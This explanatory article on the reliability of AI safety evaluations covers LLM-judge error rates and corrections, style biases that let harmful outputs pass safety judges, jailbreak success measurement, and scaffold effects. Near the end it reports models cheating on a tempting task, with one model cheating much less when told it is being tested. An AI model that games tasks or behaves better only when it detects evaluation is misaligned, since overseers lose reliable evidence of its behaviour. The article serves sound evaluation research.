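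Controlling for fatigue changed the results substantially. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared consequence distorts the relationship between its causes. But a real researcher might believe that inflammation causes depression partly through fatigue, and would then be right to control for fatigue when estimating the direct effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad ran that version as a second set of six specifications and found effects close to zero, none of them significant. The data fit both causal models equally well. Screening therefore reduced 1,216 scattered results to two clear answers, but deciding which is right would take further research.

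### The dispute over what a multiverse is for

Researchers disagree about how much even a careful multiverse analysis can establish. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman distinguish between using one to criticise a study, to persuade readers and to draw an inference about the world. They are most comfortable with the first use. Gelman helped to introduce the term in a 2016 paper that re-examined a study of women's fertility and political attitudes. He and his co-authors drew their alternatives partly from choices the original researchers had made in other publications, and they wanted to show how easily the results could have come out differently. Even a mixture of estimands can be useful for that purpose, because researchers are also free to switch between questions.

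Rohrer has used a specification curve to try to persuade readers that birth order makes almost no difference to traits such as risk taking. This works when the results are nearly uniform and readers accept the list of specifications. When readers don't accept the list, a second team can build its own multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues report that Orben and Przybylski found only a small association between digital technology and adolescent well-being, while Twenge and colleagues used the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media and well-being for girls. Part of the argument was about measurement. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that Orben and Przybylski included more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being. They estimate that a single item from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the full version.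 Measures that noisy pull an association towards zero, much as the keyword searches did.

Inference is harder still, because it requires agreement on what belongs in the multiverse. Jessica Hullman, in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the joint paper, sees no reason why people who can't agree on one analysis should find it easier to agree on a set of them. She also notes that an AI agent can now take a published paper, find the decision points and generate the alternatives with very little human effort. Labour therefore no longer limits the number of specifications, but someone still has to judge which ones make sense.

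A recent exchange in political science concerned who should decide which models are defensible. Ganslmeier and Vlandas had tested several well-known claims across a very large set of models and found the results unstable. Auspurg replied that many of the models were unjustified and, according to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), that including such models can vastly overstate uncertainty and obscure robust findings. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered that scholars also disagree about what is justified, such as which countries to study or which index of democracy to use. They argued that narrowing the set of models too early risks assuming away the uncertainty the analysis was supposed to measure. They added that more than 65% of the estimates were non-significant even among the models Auspurg accepted. This is weaker evidence of instability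 than it may seem, because an imprecise estimate can be non-significant and still agree with the others.

Both sides describe a real danger for a company testing its own safety method. A long list of carelessly chosen specifications can hide a real effect, but a company that shortens its own list can remove the unfavourable results. A reasonable compromise is for the company to write down its reasons for each exclusion before the analysis, then report the narrow set as the main result and publish the wider set beside it. Readers who disagree with an exclusion can then put the specification back.

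The share of supportive specifications is not the probability that the claim is true, even when the list is well chosen. In each of the lab's multiverses of 16, the language-model judge accounts for 12 specifications and the classifier for four. If the reduction appears only under the language-model judge, 75% of the specifications support the claim, even though only one of the two judges does. The language-model judge has more specifications only because it sometimes returns unreadable verdicts, which the lab could treat in more than one way. If the lab settled on one treatment, the share would fall to 50% without anyone learning anything new about the training.

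To get a probability, someone would have to estimate how likely each specification is to be the right one, because running them all doesn't show this. The 12 agreeing results also aren't 12 independent confirmations, since they come from the same outputs and the same judge. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this misreading as the "illusion of probability". As an alternative, they describe treating every result from a justified specification as possible, however rarely it occurs. The lab would then report the full range and say which judge produced each end. Under this approach, a single bad specification can stretch the range as far as a hundred could, so careful screening matters even more.

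## Whether an effect holds across judges

The lab measured a 20-point reduction in harmful answers with its first judge and a 10-point reduction with its second. The lab needs to know how each judge errs to tell how much that gap matters. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that a judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it labels harmless. In practice, the true labels come from careful human raters who apply the lab's own definition of harm.

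### How judge error changes the size of an effect

If a model's true rate of harmful output is p, the judge will on average report a rate of

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the harmful outputs that the judge catches, and the second is the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

Suppose 40% of the original model's outputs and 20% of the retrained model's outputs are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Out of 100 outputs from the original model, the judge flags 36 of the 40 harmful ones and 12 of the 60 harmless ones, for a rate of 48%. For the retrained model, it flags 18 of 20 and 16 of 80, for a rate of 34%. The lab measures a reduction of 14 percentage points when the real reduction is 20.

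Subtracting one rate from the other gives a simple rule:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The multiplier, 0.7 here, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags outputs at random. The crude keyword searches in the previous section had a J of 0.2, which is why they shrank a 20-point effect to 4 points.

If the judge errs at the same rates on both models and does better than chance, the measured effect is too small but has the right sign. The relative drop shrinks more, to 29% instead of 50%. The judge would still flag 20% of responses from a model that never gave harmful help. The better the training works, the larger the share of flags that are mistakes, with 12 of 48 for the original model and 16 of 34 for the retrained one.

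The rule also means that judges can report different effects without contradicting each other. A true reduction of 25 points would appear as 20 points under a judge with a J of 0.8 and as 10 points under a judge with a J of 0.4. The lab's two judges may therefore have measured the same effect on different scales.

### Errors that differ between the two models

The rule fails if the judge's errors depend on which model wrote the output. Suppose the training changes only the model's style. The retrained model still gives harmful help 40% of the time, but it uses more cautious language, and the judge's sensitivity to its outputs falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Out of 100 outputs, the judge now flags 24 of the 40 harmful ones and still flags 12 of the 60 harmless ones. The observed rate therefore falls 12 points, from 48% to 36%, although the model is as harmful as before.

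In general, the observed reduction is the sum of three terms:

- the true reduction × J for the original model's outputs
- the retrained model's true rate × the fall in sensitivity
- (1 − that rate) × the rise in specificity

Only the first term has anything to do with safety, and more prompts won't remove the other two.

The bias can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the training does cut the true rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20%, but the new model's refusals discuss the danger at length and the judge mistakes more of them for harmful answers, so its specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The observed rate then rises from 48% to 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which researchers found that two of their judges often mislabelled a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

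Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are each harmful half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected attack success rates are 60% and 46%. Those numbers imply a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second. J is 0.6 for both, so an equal J doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either.

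Epidemiologists have studied this problem, which they call differential misclassification, since the 1950s. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their work to language models and suggests asking whether a judge's errors preserve, inflate or reverse the specific comparison someone wants to make. Even if a judge passes every general check, a lab may not know how the judge's errors affect the comparison between its own two models.

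### Correcting for the errors

If the lab knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the first formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to model judges. In the running example, the correction changes an observed 48% to 0.28 / 0.7, or 40%, and an observed 34% to 0.14 / 0.7, or 20%.

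The lab has to estimate the two error rates from outputs that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual estimates. Sensitivity is the fraction of human-labelled harmful outputs that the judge also flags, and specificity is the fraction of human-labelled harmless outputs that it doesn't flag. These estimates can be rough. If the lab labels 100 of the retrained model's outputs and 20 are harmful, it has only those 20 from which to estimate sensitivity.

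Labelling only the original model's outputs to save money, and using the same error rates for both models, would increase the false gain in the style example. The retrained model's 36% would become 0.16 / 0.7, or about 23%, and the gain would grow from 12 points to 17. With the judge's sensitivity of 0.6 on the retrained model's outputs, the corrected rate is 0.16 / 0.4, or 40%, and the gain disappears.

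*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. The test measured knowledge rather than safety, so the right answers were known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen and Gemma 4 31B scored it 11.5 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

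Separate labels for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals became too wide to be useful because dividing by a J near zero magnifies small errors in the estimates. Under Mistral Large, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's scores on the remaining outputs only to refine it. When the judge is poor, its scores get little weight. In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma 3's lead, putting it at about 14 points.

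Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and treats these as warning signs rather than a pass mark. That caution is justified because, on maths questions, the shared correction led to one model being declared the winner even though the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was statistically indistinguishable from zero for both judges.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another, and recommends reporting a range of possible values when the labelled sample doesn't cover the system under test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that human labels from both sides of a comparison can be used to estimate the bias or at least bound it. A safety intervention deliberately changes the model's outputs, so a lab testing one has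 particular reason to collect new human labels for outputs with and without it.

### How accurate safety judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdicts of three human annotators on 596 outputs. One judge was a classifier trained to detect harmful answers, and the others were small general-purpose models given short grading instructions. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful outputs, while the general-purpose models caught 65%, 17% and 6%.

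Gao's figures imply that people labelled about 45% of the outputs harmful. On the same outputs, the classifier would give an attack success rate of about 53%, and the general models about 36%, 8% and 3%. The classifier's implied specificity is about 0.84, which gives a J of 0.81, while the weakest model's J is about 0.05.

These results probably overstate the classifier's performance, because its developers built this dataset to validate it. They may also understate the performance of the general models, which had roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and used instructions that Gao had not tuned. The results don't cover the strongest current models, but evaluators do use small models as judges because they are cheap and run on a single machine.

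Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the harmful outputs that the judge missed. It also needs a separate precision for each model, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer. In the running example, precision is 75% for the original model and 53% for the retrained one, which gives corrected rates of 36% and 18%. Using 75% for both would raise the retrained model's corrected rate to about 26%.

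#### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) gives a much bleaker estimate. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. They tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. For undisguised requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on outputs from Gemma-27B.

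Those numbers describe how judges perform only on outputs that a separate judge, StrongREJECT, had already called harmful. The researchers sent only these outputs to human labellers to save money, since most attacks fail and most outputs are obvious refusals. Most of the easy cases are therefore missing. Suppose a test produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals that a judge always labels correctly and 100 are hard cases on which it guesses. Its accuracy is 95% on the whole test and 50% on the hard cases. The selection also leaves out every harmful output that StrongREJECT missed, so nobody can calculate StrongREJECT's sensitivity from these labels.

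The paper also contradicts itself in places. It gives the number of labels as 6,442 in one passage, although its two batches add up to 6,642. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs but swaps their percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The judges' average accuracy before the researchers selected easier requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. None of these slips changes the main result, but the second could seriously mislead a reader, because people judged only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flagged outputs to be harmful.

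That 22% is arguably the most useful number in the study. The human labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work. This standard is fairly lenient, and a stricter one would have left even fewer true positives.

Repeated attempts make false alarms far more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and a tester tries each request 50 times and counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the mistakes are independent, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to fail on about 39% of requests. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the researchers' main example, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards. A defence that only changed the judge's error rate could look very effective against such an attack.

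### What style does to a judge's verdict

When a judge is used to test an intervention, its average accuracy matters less than whether its errors change if the intervention alters how the model writes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style affects judges' errors, using 100 outputs, half harmful and half harmless. They had a language model rewrite each output in three styles, then had people label the rewrites to check that the rewriting had not changed which outputs were harmful. The new labels matched the original ones almost perfectly.

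Rewriting the outputs as bullet points had almost no effect on the judges, but rewriting them in a storytelling style had a larger one. With the storytelling style, the sensitivity of one judge, the HarmBench classifier, fell from 0.88 to 0.64, while its specificity rose from 0.78 to 0.86. There were only 50 harmful outputs, so the fall in sensitivity means the classifier missed 12 more of them.

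The table shows what the lab would find if its training only made the model write like a storyteller. It uses the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured and assumes that 40% of outputs are truly harmful both before and after training.

| Judge | Rate with original style | Rate with storytelling style | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 48.4% | 34.0% | −14.4 points |
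| ShieldGemma | 26.0% | 14.4% | −11.6 points |
| WildGuard | 46.4% | 38.8% | −7.6 points |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 45.6% | 50.0% | +4.4 points |

Three of the four judges would show an improvement that does not exist. A lab that used the HarmBench classifier and checked the result with ShieldGemma would find close agreement.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied judges that pick the safer of two answers. They tested 11 models from five families on 2,303 pairs of answers. In one experiment, they added an apology to a copy of each answer and paired it with the original. The two were equally safe, so a good judge should have called a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time. Command R tended to prefer the original, and Command R Plus had little preference either way.

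That experiment exaggerates the practical effect, because a slight preference can decide every comparison when the answers are otherwise the same. In a more realistic experiment, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to one model's answers. Win rates shifted by more than 2 percentage points for nine of the 11 judges, and the largest shift was 15 points, which is still big enough to create a false safety gain. The judges agreed with human verdicts 62% to 71% of the time, and those that agreed more often were not reliably more resistant to style.

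A newer study, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller problem. The researchers gave eight judges 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals, and added fixed passages that changed how a reply sounded but left its text intact. Most judges' verdicts barely changed. GPT-4o-mini did worst, changing 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" when one of the passages made harmful replies sound like refusals. The same passage changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4 had a different weakness, with 12.3% of its verdicts changing, while another purpose-built safety model's verdicts never changed by more than they normally vary between runs.

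The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues used newer judges and asked for a verdict on each reply separately, so style could change a verdict only by outweighing the content, not by breaking a tie between two replies. Their results make it hard to defend the general claim that safety judges grade style instead of substance. Together, the studies suggest that some judges have particular weaknesses, and that an evaluator can't tell which without testing them.

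The passage changed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B but only 8% on replies from GPT-4. The same change of style can therefore bias two models' scores by different amounts. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and look only for actionable harmful content, the share of changed verdicts dropped from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original instructions had already warned the judge about this kind of reply, so giving a judge a sensible instruction doesn't ensure that the judge follows it.

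### Judges that agree and are wrong

Judges' mistakes overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they made mistakes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. That task was not about safety, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same pattern in safety judgments. For several kinds of harmful request, its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels.

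Judges from different companies can still share a bias. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 replies and asked them to label each one as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three lowest figures came from small models made by Meta, Google and Alibaba, and a small model from Mistral later behaved the same way.

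All four small judges tended to make the same mistake, labelling replies as evasions when they presented harmful information as fiction or history. The grading instructions mentioned fiction and educational overviews in their description of evasion, and the judges apparently reacted to those surface features. A reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 152 compliant replies. Meta's small model labelled 8 of them as compliant, Google's 14 and Mistral's 2. A lab that used any one of these three judges and checked it against the other two would have seen high agreement and concluded that the tested model almost never complied.

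Overall agreement with a better judge hid the problem. On a second set of 900 replies, Meta's model found no compliance but still agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time. The reference judge had labelled about 72% of those replies as refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have scored nearly as well. Bin Safi proposes the free check of printing how often each judge uses each label and looking into any label that one judge hardly ever uses and others use often.

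The reference judge was also imperfect. Human annotators labelled a sample from each set, and their labels imply compliance rates of 27% and 28%, compared with 17% and 15% for the reference judge on the same items. The samples were small, and pairs of annotators agreed on only 85% and 79% of the items they both labelled. Every correction in this section treats human labels as correct, so any errors or disagreements in those labels affect the corrected results.

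Judges can also share a definition of harm that differs from the lab's. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from their built-in view. If a lab gives its judges an unusual definition, two of them may agree because both ignored it.

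### When a second judge is a real test

A second judge tests the first only if it would probably disagree with the first when the effect is an artefact. In the storytelling example, ShieldGemma would repeat the HarmBench classifier's error, while LLaMA Guard 3 would expose it. The lab could have predicted this from the judges' error rates on restyled outputs, but not from their makers or general reputations.

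Running the same judge again is the weakest check. Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini on each reply, and the share of changed verdicts fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Giving the same model different instructions can be a better test than switching models, as the drop to 1.7% shows. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses one underlying model across several scoring methods so that any difference can be attributed to the method rather than the model.

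The lab can use Eiras and colleagues' design. It would compare the two models' outputs and note what else the training had changed, such as length, apologies or the use of fiction. It would then rewrite a sample of the original model's outputs in the retrained model's style, ask people to confirm that the harm was unchanged, and run both judges on the two versions. A judge whose rate stays the same is a useful check against that change of style. The method doesn't cover changes that nobody noticed.

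The lab should also have people label a random sample of outputs from both models, without telling them which model wrote each one. A random sample can catch errors that both judges make, which occur only in outputs on which the judges agree. Labeling only the outputs on which they disagree would settle the most disputes per label but would miss those shared errors.

With those labels, the lab can correct each judge's results separately and see whether the 20 points and the 10 points converge. If they do, the original gap was only a difference in scale. It is more serious if the judges show effects in opposite directions, by more than chance would explain. A judge that is better than random and makes the same errors on both models can't reverse an effect, so at least one of the two judges must make different errors on the two models. If the judges agree, the lab can't conclude from this whether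 their errors differ between the models. Whether voting or another way of pooling judges can help also depends on how much their errors overlap.

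## Whether an effect holds across metrics, test formats and statistical models

After the lab has chosen a judge, its result can still change with the metric, the test format or the statistical model. How to interpret a change depends on which of these caused it.

Suppose the retrained chatbot gives harmful help less often but refuses 15% of harmless requests, up from 5%. The two results are compatible because the metrics measure different harms. Whether the model is safer overall depends on how many unnecessary refusals people would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

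The same question can be asked in different test formats. If the improvement appears when the model writes its own answers but disappears when it picks from a list, one format may be measuring it badly, or the improvement may occur in only one kind of exchange. The lab then has to find the fault in the test or limit its claim to the format that resembles real use.

Statistical models are different calculations on the same scores. When their results differ, there may be too little data to settle the answer, or one model may rest on a false assumption. The models may also estimate different quantities, such as the odds and the rates in the lab's first analysis.

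### Six models in four configurations

All three kinds of variation appear in a study of scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to produce one answer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, in versions available in February 2026. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

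- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, a second copy of the model that looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements. The first copy can then revise its answer.
- Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has separate calls to the model ("workers") answer them, and combines the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias in answers about short passages, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether a model sides with a user's stated opinion. The fourth, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The design produced 62,808 answers, and Gringras analysed the 60,112 that remained after exclusions.

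Across the four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Gringras preregistered that differences within 2 points would count as equivalent. ReAct and the critic met that standard, but map-reduce did not, since its safe rate was 7.3 points lower than that of direct answers (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

### The missing answer options

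Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the workers' prompts. When Gringras traced a sample of runs, half of the 150 original questions contained option markers, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did. The workers were therefore answering open-ended questions, and a final call had to turn their answers into a choice from the list.

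To test how much the missing options mattered, Gringras put them back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of its loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. The extra text also changed the workers' instructions in other ways, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the missing options, but that effect probably explains much of the loss for most of the models.

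A small comparison supports this reading. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek's model, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with the LangChain software, in which workers also received the original question, lowered it by 4 points.

The 7.3-point difference is therefore real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but it is poor evidence that map-reduce makes a model less safe in ordinary use, where questions seldom come with a list of options that the scaffold could lose.

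Gringras also compared the formats directly by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table includes two control tests, one of facts about AI and one of general knowledge (MMLU). Percentages for these two tests are the share of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
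| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

These differences of roughly 5 to 20 points combine a change of format with a change of scorer, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while a model judged the open-ended ones. If the judge had been equally lenient everywhere, the control scores would have risen too, and they didn't. But the judge used separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on only some of them. Some of the samples were also small, with 30 questions from TruthfulQA and 10 about AI.

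The gap between formats also varied by model, which is a more serious problem for comparing two systems. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 gained only 2.9 points from the open-ended format, while Opus 4.6 gained 32.9. GPT-5.2 therefore scored as less sycophantic than Opus 4.6 in multiple-choice form (57.1% against 42.1%) but more sycophantic in open-ended form (60.0% against 75.0%). If a safety intervention changes how a model handles lists of options, a lab that tests in only one format could misjudge the intervention's effect, just as it could with a judge whose errors differ between the two models.

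### Trade-offs that an average hides

The critic is the closest thing in the study to a safety intervention. Its near-zero average effect is misleading because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points and the sycophancy score by 2.1, but lowered the BBQ score by about 7.5.

The loss on BBQ is a trade-off between two kinds of question. Half of the BBQ passages don't contain the answer, so the unbiased response is that nobody can tell. The critic raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the other half, where the passage does contain the answer. Someone who measured only how often the model avoided an unfounded guess would therefore conclude that the critic helped. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls constant and changed only the reviewing instructions. Strongly worded instructions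 to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. When the passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

Map-reduce reduced GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless prompts from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement, but it also reduced Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts from 94.4% to 83.2%. The score on the combined refusal benchmark rose by 8.4 points overall. The benchmark contains three harmless prompts for every unsafe one, so lowering both refusal rates by 10 percentage points would raise the score by 5 points. Evaluators should report the two rates separately, because the right balance between them depends on who will use the model and for what.

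Averaging across models can hide effects just as much. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. These changes don't cancel out in practice, because each model is deployed separately. A claim that the scaffold has no effect on sycophancy would be false for both models, and each developer would need the result for its own model.

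### Different analyses of the same answers

Gringras's primary specification curve has 18 specifications, combining three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two treatments of unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73. A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices and had 384 specifications, of which 256 included map-reduce. The odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of these, and significantly so in 233.

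The agreement among the 18 specifications is weaker support than it looks because they share two choices that could affect the result. Some leave out the sycophancy questions and others leave out the refusal tests, but all of them keep BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce did harm, and all use the multiple-choice versions. The result could depend on those benchmarks or that format and still hold in all 18 specifications.

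The critic's results were much less consistent. The main analysis found a small decline in safety, but 74.2% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement. Because the critic helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others, a modest change in what is averaged could reverse the sign of the overall effect.

Statistical significance also changed more easily than effect size. ReAct's 0.8-point decline was significant with all six models. Without Opus 4.6, the decline was 0.5 points and no longer significant, but in both analyses ReAct made almost no practical difference to the average.

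The choice of effect measure mattered a little. The pooled rates of 75.9% and 68.6% give an odds ratio of about 0.69 for map-reduce, while Gringras's regression, which adjusts for the model and the benchmark, gives 0.64. The two figures measure slightly different things, because odds ratios generally change when an analyst adjusts for other influences on the outcome, even if those influences are perfectly balanced between the groups.

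For single models, how unreadable answers were treated could matter more. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's answers were unreadable under map-reduce, compared with 0.3% of its direct answers. Its loss was 14.7 points if Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe and 10.7 points if they were left out. For Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct, the same choice turned a 1.6-point loss into a 0.6-point gain.

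Changing the scorer had larger effects than most of the statistical choices. On the refusal tests, Gringras compared a model judge with a program that detects refusals by searching for keywords. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, it showed DeepSeek's safety boundary softening by 14.2 points, while the judge showed a shift of 3.6 points in the other direction. It also gave a rate of 39.3% for information leaking through the scaffolds' internal calls, compared with 4.4% from the judge. The fifth finding, a drop in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, was similar with both scorers, at 15.3 points with one and 13.7 with the other. The keyword program seems to have misclassified some long, explanatory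 answers as partial compliance.

### Whether one number can rank models

Developers and buyers often want a single safety score. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and personality tests, offers a way to ask whether such a score would rank models reliably if the evaluator had chosen other benchmarks. In its simplest form, the generalizability coefficient is

G = M / (M + E/n)

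where M is the variance of the models' true average scores, E is the variance that arises because models do relatively better on some benchmarks than on others, and n is the number of benchmarks. G is 1 if every benchmark would rank the models identically and 0 if the average reveals no lasting differences between them. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't lower G, since it leaves the ranking alone.

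Gringras estimated G at 0.251. Under the simple formula, the error variance in the average is about three times the real variance between models. Reaching a G of 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks of the same kind instead of four.

However, the 95% interval for the composite score's reliability runs from 0.000 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). The 60,112 answers don't narrow it much, presumably because they come from only six models and four benchmarks, and a more precise estimate needs more of both. Gringras concludes that the composite score shouldn't determine whether a company deploys a model. That follows, because nobody has shown that the score is reliable, though the interval doesn't show that it's unreliable either.

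The calculation also treats the four benchmarks as a sample from a larger set of acceptable ones. Evaluators usually pick benchmarks because they are well known or cover a particular harm, so it is hard to say what larger set these four represent.

### How reanalysis changed the results

An earlier analysis of the same study appeared in February 2026 as *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The October version corrected the data and changed several results.

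| Result | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Pooled effect of map-reduce | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Change in sycophancy score under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 | −16.8 and +18.8 points | −16.8 and +18.8 points |
| BBQ gain from the open-ended format | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Effect of the three scaffolds on the pooled sycophancy score | +2.1 to +2.5 points | +0.3 to +2.1 points |
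| Share of variance explained by the benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Generalizability coefficient (95% interval) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |

One cause was a labelling error rather than a defensible difference in analysis. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced 2,000 sycophancy answers recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's, and the October analysis left them out. Removing them accounts for nearly all of the rise in the average direct sycophancy score, from 29.2% to 33.8%.

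The BBQ gap shrank from 16.2 to 4.9 points because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%. The original gap had been one of the study's most striking results, so even a large effect may not be stable.

The February post also overstated its results. It concluded from the coefficient of 0.000 that no composite safety score could be reliable, although the interval already reached 0.752. It described the scaffold effect as really a format effect, whereas Gringras's later account attributes only part of the loss to the missing options. Checking the February result across all 384 specifications would not have revealed the mislabelled answers, because reanalysing a finished dataset means accepting its labels.

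### Prompt wording and simulated users

Alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as cheating or deception, may depend even more on wording than Gringras's benchmarks of fairly ordinary failings, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Telling the model, in one added line, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

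The newer model cheated less with either wording, but its advantage was 23 points without the line and 46 with it. A developer who had tested only the version with the line would have reported twice the improvement. The version without the line is the better guide to ordinary use, where nobody announces a test. This result comes from a single task, so it can't show how often wording matters this much.

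Microsoft researchers studied a wider set of choices in a test for deception. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs an audit from a written specification. Researchers record the target behaviour, the scoring rules, the test scenarios, and the models that play the user and the judge. The software stores each stage's output, so researchers can change one choice and rerun only what depends on it.

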